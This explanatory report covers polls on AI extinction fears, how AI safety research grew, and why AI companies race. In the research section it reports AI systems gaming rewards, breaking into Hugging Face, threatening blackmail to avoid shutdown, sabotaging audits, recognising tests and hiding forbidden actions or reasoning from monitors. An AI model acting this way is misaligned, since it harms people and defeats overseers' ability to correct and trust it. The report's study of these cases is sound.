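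Nuclear war came first in the British poll, with 55%, followed by climate change and pandemics. Americans also worry more about nuclear weapons than about AI. In another YouGov poll, about 70% were concerned that nuclear weapons could end the human race, whether or not they used AI, while concern about AI ranged from 37% of people who never used it to 63% of frequent users. The British figure for AI, 17%, is far lower than the American 46% from the same year, mainly because Britons had to choose between possible catastrophes while Americans could say they were concerned about all of them.

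### How the question changes the answer

Estimates of public alarm range from 17% to 73%, depending on the question asked. The October 2025 figure in the next table comes from a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The 27% figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

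| What people said | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival** | US adults, September 2026 | 73% |
| **At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity** | US adults, September 2026 | 63% |
| **Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity** | US adults, October 2025 | 53% |
| **Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI** | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
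| **First thoughts about AI concern its apocalyptic potential** | British adults, 2023 | 17% |

The highest figure comes from the statement that is easiest to accept. Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance can truthfully be "very concerned" about what AI "could potentially" do, because the outcome would be so terrible. The drop from 53% to 27% is harder to explain, since both questions were about what was likely. Other measures of worry held steady or rose over those eight months, so opinion did not halve. "Destroy humanity" may suggest ruin short of extinction, and registered voters differ from adults as a whole. But a difference this large also suggests that many people have no settled view and form one when a pollster asks.

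People rank extinction low when they can compare it with other worries. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned about some technology ending the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy. Hoes and Gilardi similarly found that people think immediate harms are more likely than existential ones. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. FAI's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control.

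Jobs worry more people than almost anything else about AI. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. But only 36% of employed people told YouGov (2026) in April 2026 that they were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI, about the same as the 35% in July 2023. Respondents were also more likely to expect negative effects on society (46%) than on their own lives (28%).

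In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, more respondents named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern (29%) than blackouts (24%) or job losses (21%). While 37% favoured a new data centre nearby, only 23% did if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and 12% if it added $50.

Opposition to data centres also varies by poll. Politico's pollster found 28% against a local data centre and Annenberg found 49%. Quinnipiac, which asked about an "AI data center" in March 2026, found 65%, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Timing may explain part of the gap, but the mention of AI may also have put people off.

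### Can an hour of argument change people's minds?

In March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin tested how the case for existential risk affects an audience by surveying people at a Harvard University event about the book (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

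The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the effect look bigger than it was, because the ranges are so wide that a few people near the middle can move the median by 20 points. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

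People who knew little about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A little** | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| **A moderate amount** | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| **A great deal** | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| **Expert level** | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

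The expert row shows very little because it amounts to two people changing their minds. The pattern among newcomers is clearer, but respondents reported how familiar they had been with the arguments only after the event, and an hour with Soares could have changed how much they thought they had known.

The audience was also unusual, having chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the researchers' question, unlike the audience's, did not assume that companies would go unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

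The study had no control group of people who answered twice but heard a different talk, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. At the Munk Debate, where sceptics had equal time, opinion moved slightly the other way. The Harvard result is weak evidence about the public, though it is good evidence that newcomers in a sympathetic audience will raise their estimates on the day.

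### Why worried people keep using AI and vote on other issues

Fear and use of AI have grown together. The share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four Americans used chatbots daily by early 2026. In the Yahoo News survey where 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of chatbot users called chatbots at least somewhat helpful. The same is true in Britain, where YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October 2026 that half of people used AI every week.

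People can consistently use AI and fear it, because a chatbot saves its user time today, while one person's refusal to use it would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Familiarity may increase the fear, since frequent users were much more worried about extinction than people who never used AI. But in June 2025, 51% of weekly users also expected AI to benefit society, while 27% expected it to do harm. People who use AI a lot seem to be more impressed by it, which raises both their hopes and their fears.

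Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't necessarily make it a voting issue. In the poll that Lakshya Jain described, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it off that list. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares it to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Polls had shown that this would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If he is right, opinion on AI could change quickly after a disaster. However, Jain also said that anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

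Worried voters also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% Republicans and 39% neither. Some feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He brought up the *Terminator* films in the interview, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

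The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported in March that data centres had become one of the most potent AI issues ahead of the November midterms. People can see the effect of data centres on their electricity bills, and they can ask local officials to refuse permission for new ones.

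## How did the debate change what researchers work on?

In 2015 a researcher who feared superintelligence could write essays or prove theorems about it, but had almost nothing to test. By 2026 about one in twelve papers at the leading machine learning conferences dealt with AI safety. This growth came largely from researchers looking in existing systems for small versions of the dangers feared from superintelligence.

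### Superintelligence and the cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deliberately set superintelligence aside. The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. They thought extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that nobody needed such scenarios to study accidents, meaning harm that a system's designer did not intend. They described five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

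- side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is quicker than going round it
- reward hacking, such as switching off its own camera because it earns a reward for seeing no mess
- oversight, because nobody can check every decision, and the robot might throw out a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers
- unsafe exploration, such as trying out a wet mop on an electrical socket
- changed surroundings, because habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory

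Wiener's bottle factory already contained the idea of a badly chosen objective. The new paper turned it into problems on which a student could run an experiment. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might subtract a penalty for every change to the room:

reward = task reward − λ · *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀).

Here *d* measures how far the room's present state *s*ₜ is from its starting state *s*₀, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. But a robot trained this way would also resist changes that people make, such as moving a chair. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That fails too if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because it may drop the box if it suddenly does nothing.

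Real examples of reward hacking soon followed. In December 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play a boat-racing game, rewarding it for points rather than for finishing the race. The boat went in circles hitting the same targets, repeatedly caught fire, and scored about 20% more than human players without completing the race. OpenAI's agents were also reward hacking when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

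Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to matter more as AI became more capable, and they were right about reward hacking. But the approach relies on experiments on weak systems, which cannot reveal a danger that appears only when a system understands its situation and plans ahead, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

### From a backflip to blackmail

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, found a partial answer to the oversight problem. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. Software learned to predict these choices and rewarded the robot accordingly. After about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, something hard to specify in code. OpenAI later used the same method to train ChatGPT.

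Alignment training now covers many ways of shaping a model's behaviour. In one method, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a list of written principles and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes the team's work as making Claude "helpful, honest, and harmless" and designing its persona. This work is product development as well as safety research, because customers also want a helpful and honest assistant.

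Researchers test models for dangerous capabilities to find out what malicious users could do with them. In a study published in January 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students tasks involved in making a biological weapon. Half of each group could use the internet and GPT-4, and the other half only the internet. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, a difference that could have been due to chance. By 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that newer models gave real help. The purpose of such tests is partly political. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the team's mission as speeding up coordination on safety by "producing evidence of emerging risks".

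Studies of deception show the influence of the public debate most clearly. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where the messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and a Google model each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). That purpose doesn't make the finding false, since the models did write the threats, but an exercise designed for its effect on an audience doesn't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

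In a less dramatic experiment on deception in January 2026, researchers trained models to sabotage Anthropic and checked whether the company's usual pre-release audit would catch them, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. The audit could catch an overt saboteur. The argument for existential risk concerns models that hide their intentions, which are a harder case.

### Why interpretability researchers lowered their sights

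Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings instead of judging it by its answers. In 2024, Anthropic's team found a pattern of activity in one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, nearly all of the model's answers mentioned the bridge, and the model even described itself as the bridge. If researchers could find a pattern that corresponded to deceiving the user just as reliably, they might catch a system that behaved well only because it was being tested.

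Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders. Nanda now thinks its most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably out of reach. His team turned to problems it could test on current models, as the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains. One influence was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers learned something useful without understanding the whole network. The model often recognised safety tests as tests, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

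On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to break networks down into parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. It now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to work out why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

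Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. The new deadline makes sense for people who expect much more capable systems within a year or two, since a complete theory would arrive too late to help. If they are wrong about the timing, they will have lost time they could have spent on work that takes ten years.

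It may also be too pessimistic about the science. Early researchers found single units in networks that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together almost arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence, and that the confusion came mostly from fixable flaws in an old image model. He says researchers can now understand most units even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata works for the start-up Goodfire. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

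### Counting the papers, people and money

All measures of safety research show rapid growth, but they measure different things.

| | Earlier | Latest | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety's share of papers at three leading conferences** | 0.3% (2019), 1.0% (2022) | 8.3% (2026) | A language model classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract |
| **Technical staff at AI safety organisations** | About 300 (2022) | About 600 (2025) | One person listed organisations and estimated their staff from websites |
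| **Staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work** | About 100 (2022) | About 500 (2025) | The same |

The three conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 999 in 2026, although the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place in December. The classifier had to separate safety from neighbouring subjects such as fairness and factual accuracy, and authors may have learned to describe ordinary work as safety research. The staff figures probably miss many university researchers, because they count people at organisations known for AI safety. A researcher at one Berkeley centre put its technical staff at about 18, nearly twice the estimate.

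Analysts at Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found a larger share for the early years, with safety making up 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). ETO explains that the field had no authoritative definition, so the analysts wrote their own and refined it by labelling articles by hand.

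The choice of definition is part of the wider dispute over existential risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want "AI safety" to cover any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They object to the habit of defining the field by future catastrophes. Their definition would make the field look much larger and end some of its disagreements with critics such as Gebru, but a count based on it would be little help in estimating how many people work on preventing extinction.

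Spending is harder to add up. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, judging by its published grants. It has remained the dominant donor. At the three conferences, 120 of the safety papers acknowledged its funding, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequently thanked philanthropic fund. Companies don't publish comparable figures for their own safety teams, which may well spend more than all the donors together.

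Governments have become large funders too. Britain started what became its AI safety institute with £100 million in 2023, and the institute has since had a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress gave the American institute $10 million for its first year. These budgets cover advice to ministers and tests of new models as well as research, so adding them to the donors' grants would overstate spending on research.

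### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led it. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution for steering a superintelligent system, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". The team's share of the total would therefore shrink as OpenAI added computing power. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of it by mid-2026.

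The team's best-known experiment simulated people supervising a machine smarter than themselves. Researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label the answers to a set of problems, with many mistakes, and trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model on language tasks, reaching roughly the level of GPT-3.5. It did worse at predicting which answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment training requires.

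Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was dissolving the team and moving its work into wider research. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the computing power OpenAI promised. In August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, so some of the work moved to a competitor instead of ending. The episode shows that a company's announcement is a poor measure of its research effort, because outsiders could count the team's papers but could not check its computing power.

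### MIRI turns to campaigning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, moved away from technical research. For years its staff had worked on mathematical questions such as how to design an agent that has no reason to resist being switched off. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication before research, and later that year it closed its team working on the mathematics of agents. Its leaders did not expect anyone to solve alignment in time, so they wanted to persuade governments to stop frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was part of that campaign. The institute's remaining technical researchers study questions such as how countries could verify a ban.

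This appears in the staff counts as a loss for technical research and a gain for advocacy. The growth of research is also a poor measure of how worried people are, since some of the most worried had stopped believing in the research.

### Can experts agree on the evidence?

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a scientific report on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition came out in January 2025 and second in February 2026. For the second, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full control of the text, according to Bengio's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments approve the summaries of UN climate reports line by line, which can weaken the wording but makes the findings harder for them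 to disown. Working without that approval gave the AI experts more independence but left governments less committed to the findings.

The Bengio-led AI safety reports made no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy points out, and they have not settled the main dispute. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The second edition described an "evaluation gap", according to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*, meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Agreement that these tests prove little is useful to legislators, who might otherwise mistake a passed test for proof of safety.

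The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was too slow, and the Hugging Face incident came within months of the second edition.

### Does the field only listen to itself?

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors argued in 2024 that AI safety is an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They imagined a student who reads books like *Superintelligence* in a university club, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety research on the community's forums in their spare time. They examined four activities that hold the group together: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Much of the community's money came from effective altruists, including the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried,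 whose fund and exchange collapsed in 2022.

Ahmed makes a sharper criticism in the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, which presents the community as sustained by a sense of urgency that it keeps recreating, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. The point about China applies more to those who want the United States to win a race than to the AI Futures Project, which wants the two countries to slow down together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more mildly that the field avoided academia's problems by building institutions outside universities, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a claim on a forum has survived serious criticism or is just popular with readers.

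Insiders disagree with one another more than the critics suggest. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 safety experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But 17 interviews with insiders do not refute Ahmed and her co-authors, because people can disagree about strategy and still share assumptions about which problems matter.

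In 2019, five of the nine conference papers on safety had a link to a known safety organisation or donor. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text was available had one, or 16%. Some links were probably missed, and nine papers is a very small base for comparison. But most of the recent growth clearly comes from outside the community Ahmed described, so her account fits the field's origins better than its present membership.

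### Fear or commerce?

ChatGPT made extinction a subject of public debate and, at the same time, gave companies a product with millions of users who could embarrass them. Either change could explain why safety's share of conference papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024.

About a third of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 deal with safeguards, resistance to attack, or searching for ways to make a model misbehave, all of which any company selling a chatbot would need. Only 4% deal with deception, dangerous capabilities, or controlling models that may be working against their developers. Researchers often publish such work in company reports and on blogs instead of at conferences, so the real share is higher. Even so, most of the growth in safety papers at conferences would probably have happened without the debate over extinction.

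Commercial need only partly explains what AI companies study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers from leading AI companies and universities and concluded that business incentives increasingly shape what the companies research. Yet only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medical and financial uses, misinformation or breaches of copyright, even though lawsuits had already made some of these risks expensive. Companies may study these risks privately, since a published study of a product's faults could help someone suing over it. De (2026) studied how companies talk about safety and sees this talk becoming strategic, shaped by those with the resources to influence the public and regulators. The research that companies publish may therefore partly reflect how they want to be seen.

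The debate had its clearest effect on work with little commercial value. Governments would hardly have paid for institutes to test frontier models without the warnings of 2023, and Open Philanthropy was funding alignment research years before that research had customers. The debate also supplied ideas that later became commercially valuable. Worry about superintelligence led Christiano's team to look for a way to supervise machines on tasks people cannot easily specify. The method they developed helped make a success of ChatGPT, which led many more people to worry about superintelligence.

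## Did the warnings slow the companies down or speed them up?

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all said they started their companies partly because they feared what somebody else might build. Their emails and early documents suggest that most of them meant it. There is much less evidence that this fear slowed any of the companies down before 2026.

### Founders who feared AI

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A year later he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and Thiel became an early backer. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also invested, and Musk said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology rather than make money from it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders secured a ban on military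 uses and an ethics and safety board, which apparently met only once.

Google's lead then became a reason to start OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he proposed that the mission be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

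These emails came out in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The two men wrote them in private, before they had a product to promote, so the emails are better evidence of motive than later interviews. However, each side in a lawsuit chooses which emails to disclose.

Fear of Google soon led OpenAI to seek money on Google's scale. Musk wrote in 2016 that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and at the end of 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders that they would be irrelevant without billions of dollars a year. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But it also wrote that it had to be at the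 cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. OpenAI has never invoked the promise to stop competing.

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 extended this reasoning. They argued that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them, and that a company at the frontier can influence its competitors and the law. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the field. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI nevertheless hurried to release ChatGPT that November, partly because its staff had heard a rumour that Anthropic was building a chatbot. By spring 2023, according to TechCrunch, Anthropic was telling investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

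Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", because he had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. That probably overstates Yudkowsky's influence. Google had commercial reasons to invest in AI, and its researchers invented the transformer in 2017 without help from people who feared extinction. The documents show that fear of AI helped create two or three of the leading competitors, but they can't establish how much later systems like today's would have arrived without those companies.

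### Google and Musk after ChatGPT

Google had been cautious about releasing chatbots because of its reputation, but within about two months of ChatGPT's release, the threat to its search business outweighed that concern. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it fully to the public. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, told staff that mistakes could hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's, according to CNBC. Within weeks Google was planning to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, according to an internal presentation reported by the New York Times. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

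Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the pause letter he signed. A halt to models more powerful than GPT-4 would have given him time to catch up, so critics had reason to suspect his motives. In July Musk said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic and he preferred to take part. Altman had reasoned in much the same way in 2015. Everyone who joins the race for this reason makes it harder to stop.

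### Why would a careful team take risks?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses game theory to model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a competitor wins safely, the others each get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a competitor's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

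Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore stay behind only if

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins the race. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, that level is 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.25, the leader can choose 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

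More competitors increase the risk because the leader's margin over the next team shrinks. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Less obviously, information can also increase the danger. If neither of two teams knows its own or the other's capability, the risk is 50%. Once they know, the follower can calculate exactly how much safety to give up to win, and the leader has to respond.

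The model's result on enmity helps explain why fear of AI had mixed effects. People who fear any unsafe AI, including their own, have a reason to care less about who wins. Musk and Altman also feared that one company in particular, Google, would win, and in the model that kind of fear makes everyone less safe.

### When does slowing down alone lose?

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what happens when one company slows down alone. Companies A and B are competing for a market worth 100 to whoever builds the most powerful AI first. Each has a 50% chance of winning at equal speed, but if only one slows down, the other's chance rises to 90%. The risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 5% if both slow down, 20% if one does and 40% if neither does. So if both slow down, each company's expected payoff is 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. The table gives A's expected payoff first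 and B's second.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 47.5, 47.5 | 8, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 8 | 30, 30 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 72 instead of 47.5 if B slows down, and 30 instead of 8 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race. Each then gets 30 instead of the 47.5 it would have gotten if both had slowed down, and the risk of catastrophe is eight times as high. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation this way, since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

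Checks on a mutual agreement change the calculation. Suppose both companies agree to slow down and let inspectors in. A company that cheats gets 72 if nobody notices. If the inspectors catch it early, its competitor races too and it gets only 30. When inspectors catch cheats with probability *q*, cheating is worth

72 − 42*q*,

which is less than the 47.5 from keeping the agreement once *q* is above about 58%. If a government also imposed a penalty of 20 on cheats, the threshold would fall to about 40%. So the inspectors can miss a fair amount, provided somebody acts on what they find.

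*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, describes four ways to arrange a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. One auditor could test every developer's models, and all the developers would pause if any model failed. Or the law could require tests and a pause. The proposal calls competition law an important obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies on roughly that theory in September 2026.

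In the example, the companies lose only the prize in a catastrophe. If each company also counted a catastrophe as a loss of 200, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other did. A company would get 37.5 by slowing down and 32 by racing if the other slowed down, and −32 by slowing down and −50 by racing if the other raced. Executives who say they fear extinction and race anyway must therefore believe something else, perhaps that their own speed adds little to the risk or, as Anthropic's founders believed, that a more careless competitor would win in their place. This second belief is hard to check because every company can believe the same about its competitors.

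Both models omit that real companies make this choice repeatedly, so they can reward or punish each other. The prize may also be smaller than the models assume, because competitors tend to catch up within months. Safety work can make a product better, as human feedback did for ChatGPT. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a model that includes how many steps remain before a team wins. When few remain, teams that ignore safety tend to win. But the risk in that model falls only on the reckless team, whereas everyone would suffer from a loss of control.

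People don't always race for the reasons in the table, either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress but built up a risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain who chose it. Early habits, the other player's behaviour and fear of falling behind also mattered. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is a worse bet than the prisoner's dilemma suggests because it makes opponents more likely to race too.

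### A dismissal, a letter and some promises

OpenAI's nonprofit board, a safeguard that neither model includes, could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Many of these employees stood to profit from a pending sale of shares. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a mostly new board.

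People still dispute how far Altman's dismissal was about safety. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for it, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, and that the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. A few weeks before the dismissal, Toner had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding Claude back, in contrast to the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Altman had complained about the paper. Safety was probably part of the quarrel but not its main cause. Either way, the board had the legal power to restrain the company but could not use it, because employees and an investor could take the work elsewhere.

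Several safety researchers left OpenAI the following spring, as the company dissolved its Superalignment team. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower protection is inadequate because it covers illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They did not ask anyone to delay a model, but they asked companies to stop banning criticism, set up a way to report concerns anonymously, support open debate, and not punish staff who go public after other routes fail. The letter helped make it normal for insiders to speak publicly about risk, as many did in 2026.

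The companies' most specific promises were in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out which safeguards a model would need once tests showed certain dangerous abilities, and committed Anthropic to pausing training if it could not provide them. OpenAI published a similar document that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Such a promise restricts a company little until a danger is near, so competitors can accept it more easily than an immediate pause. The frameworks led companies to add safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, but these safeguards changed how companies released models more than whether they released them.

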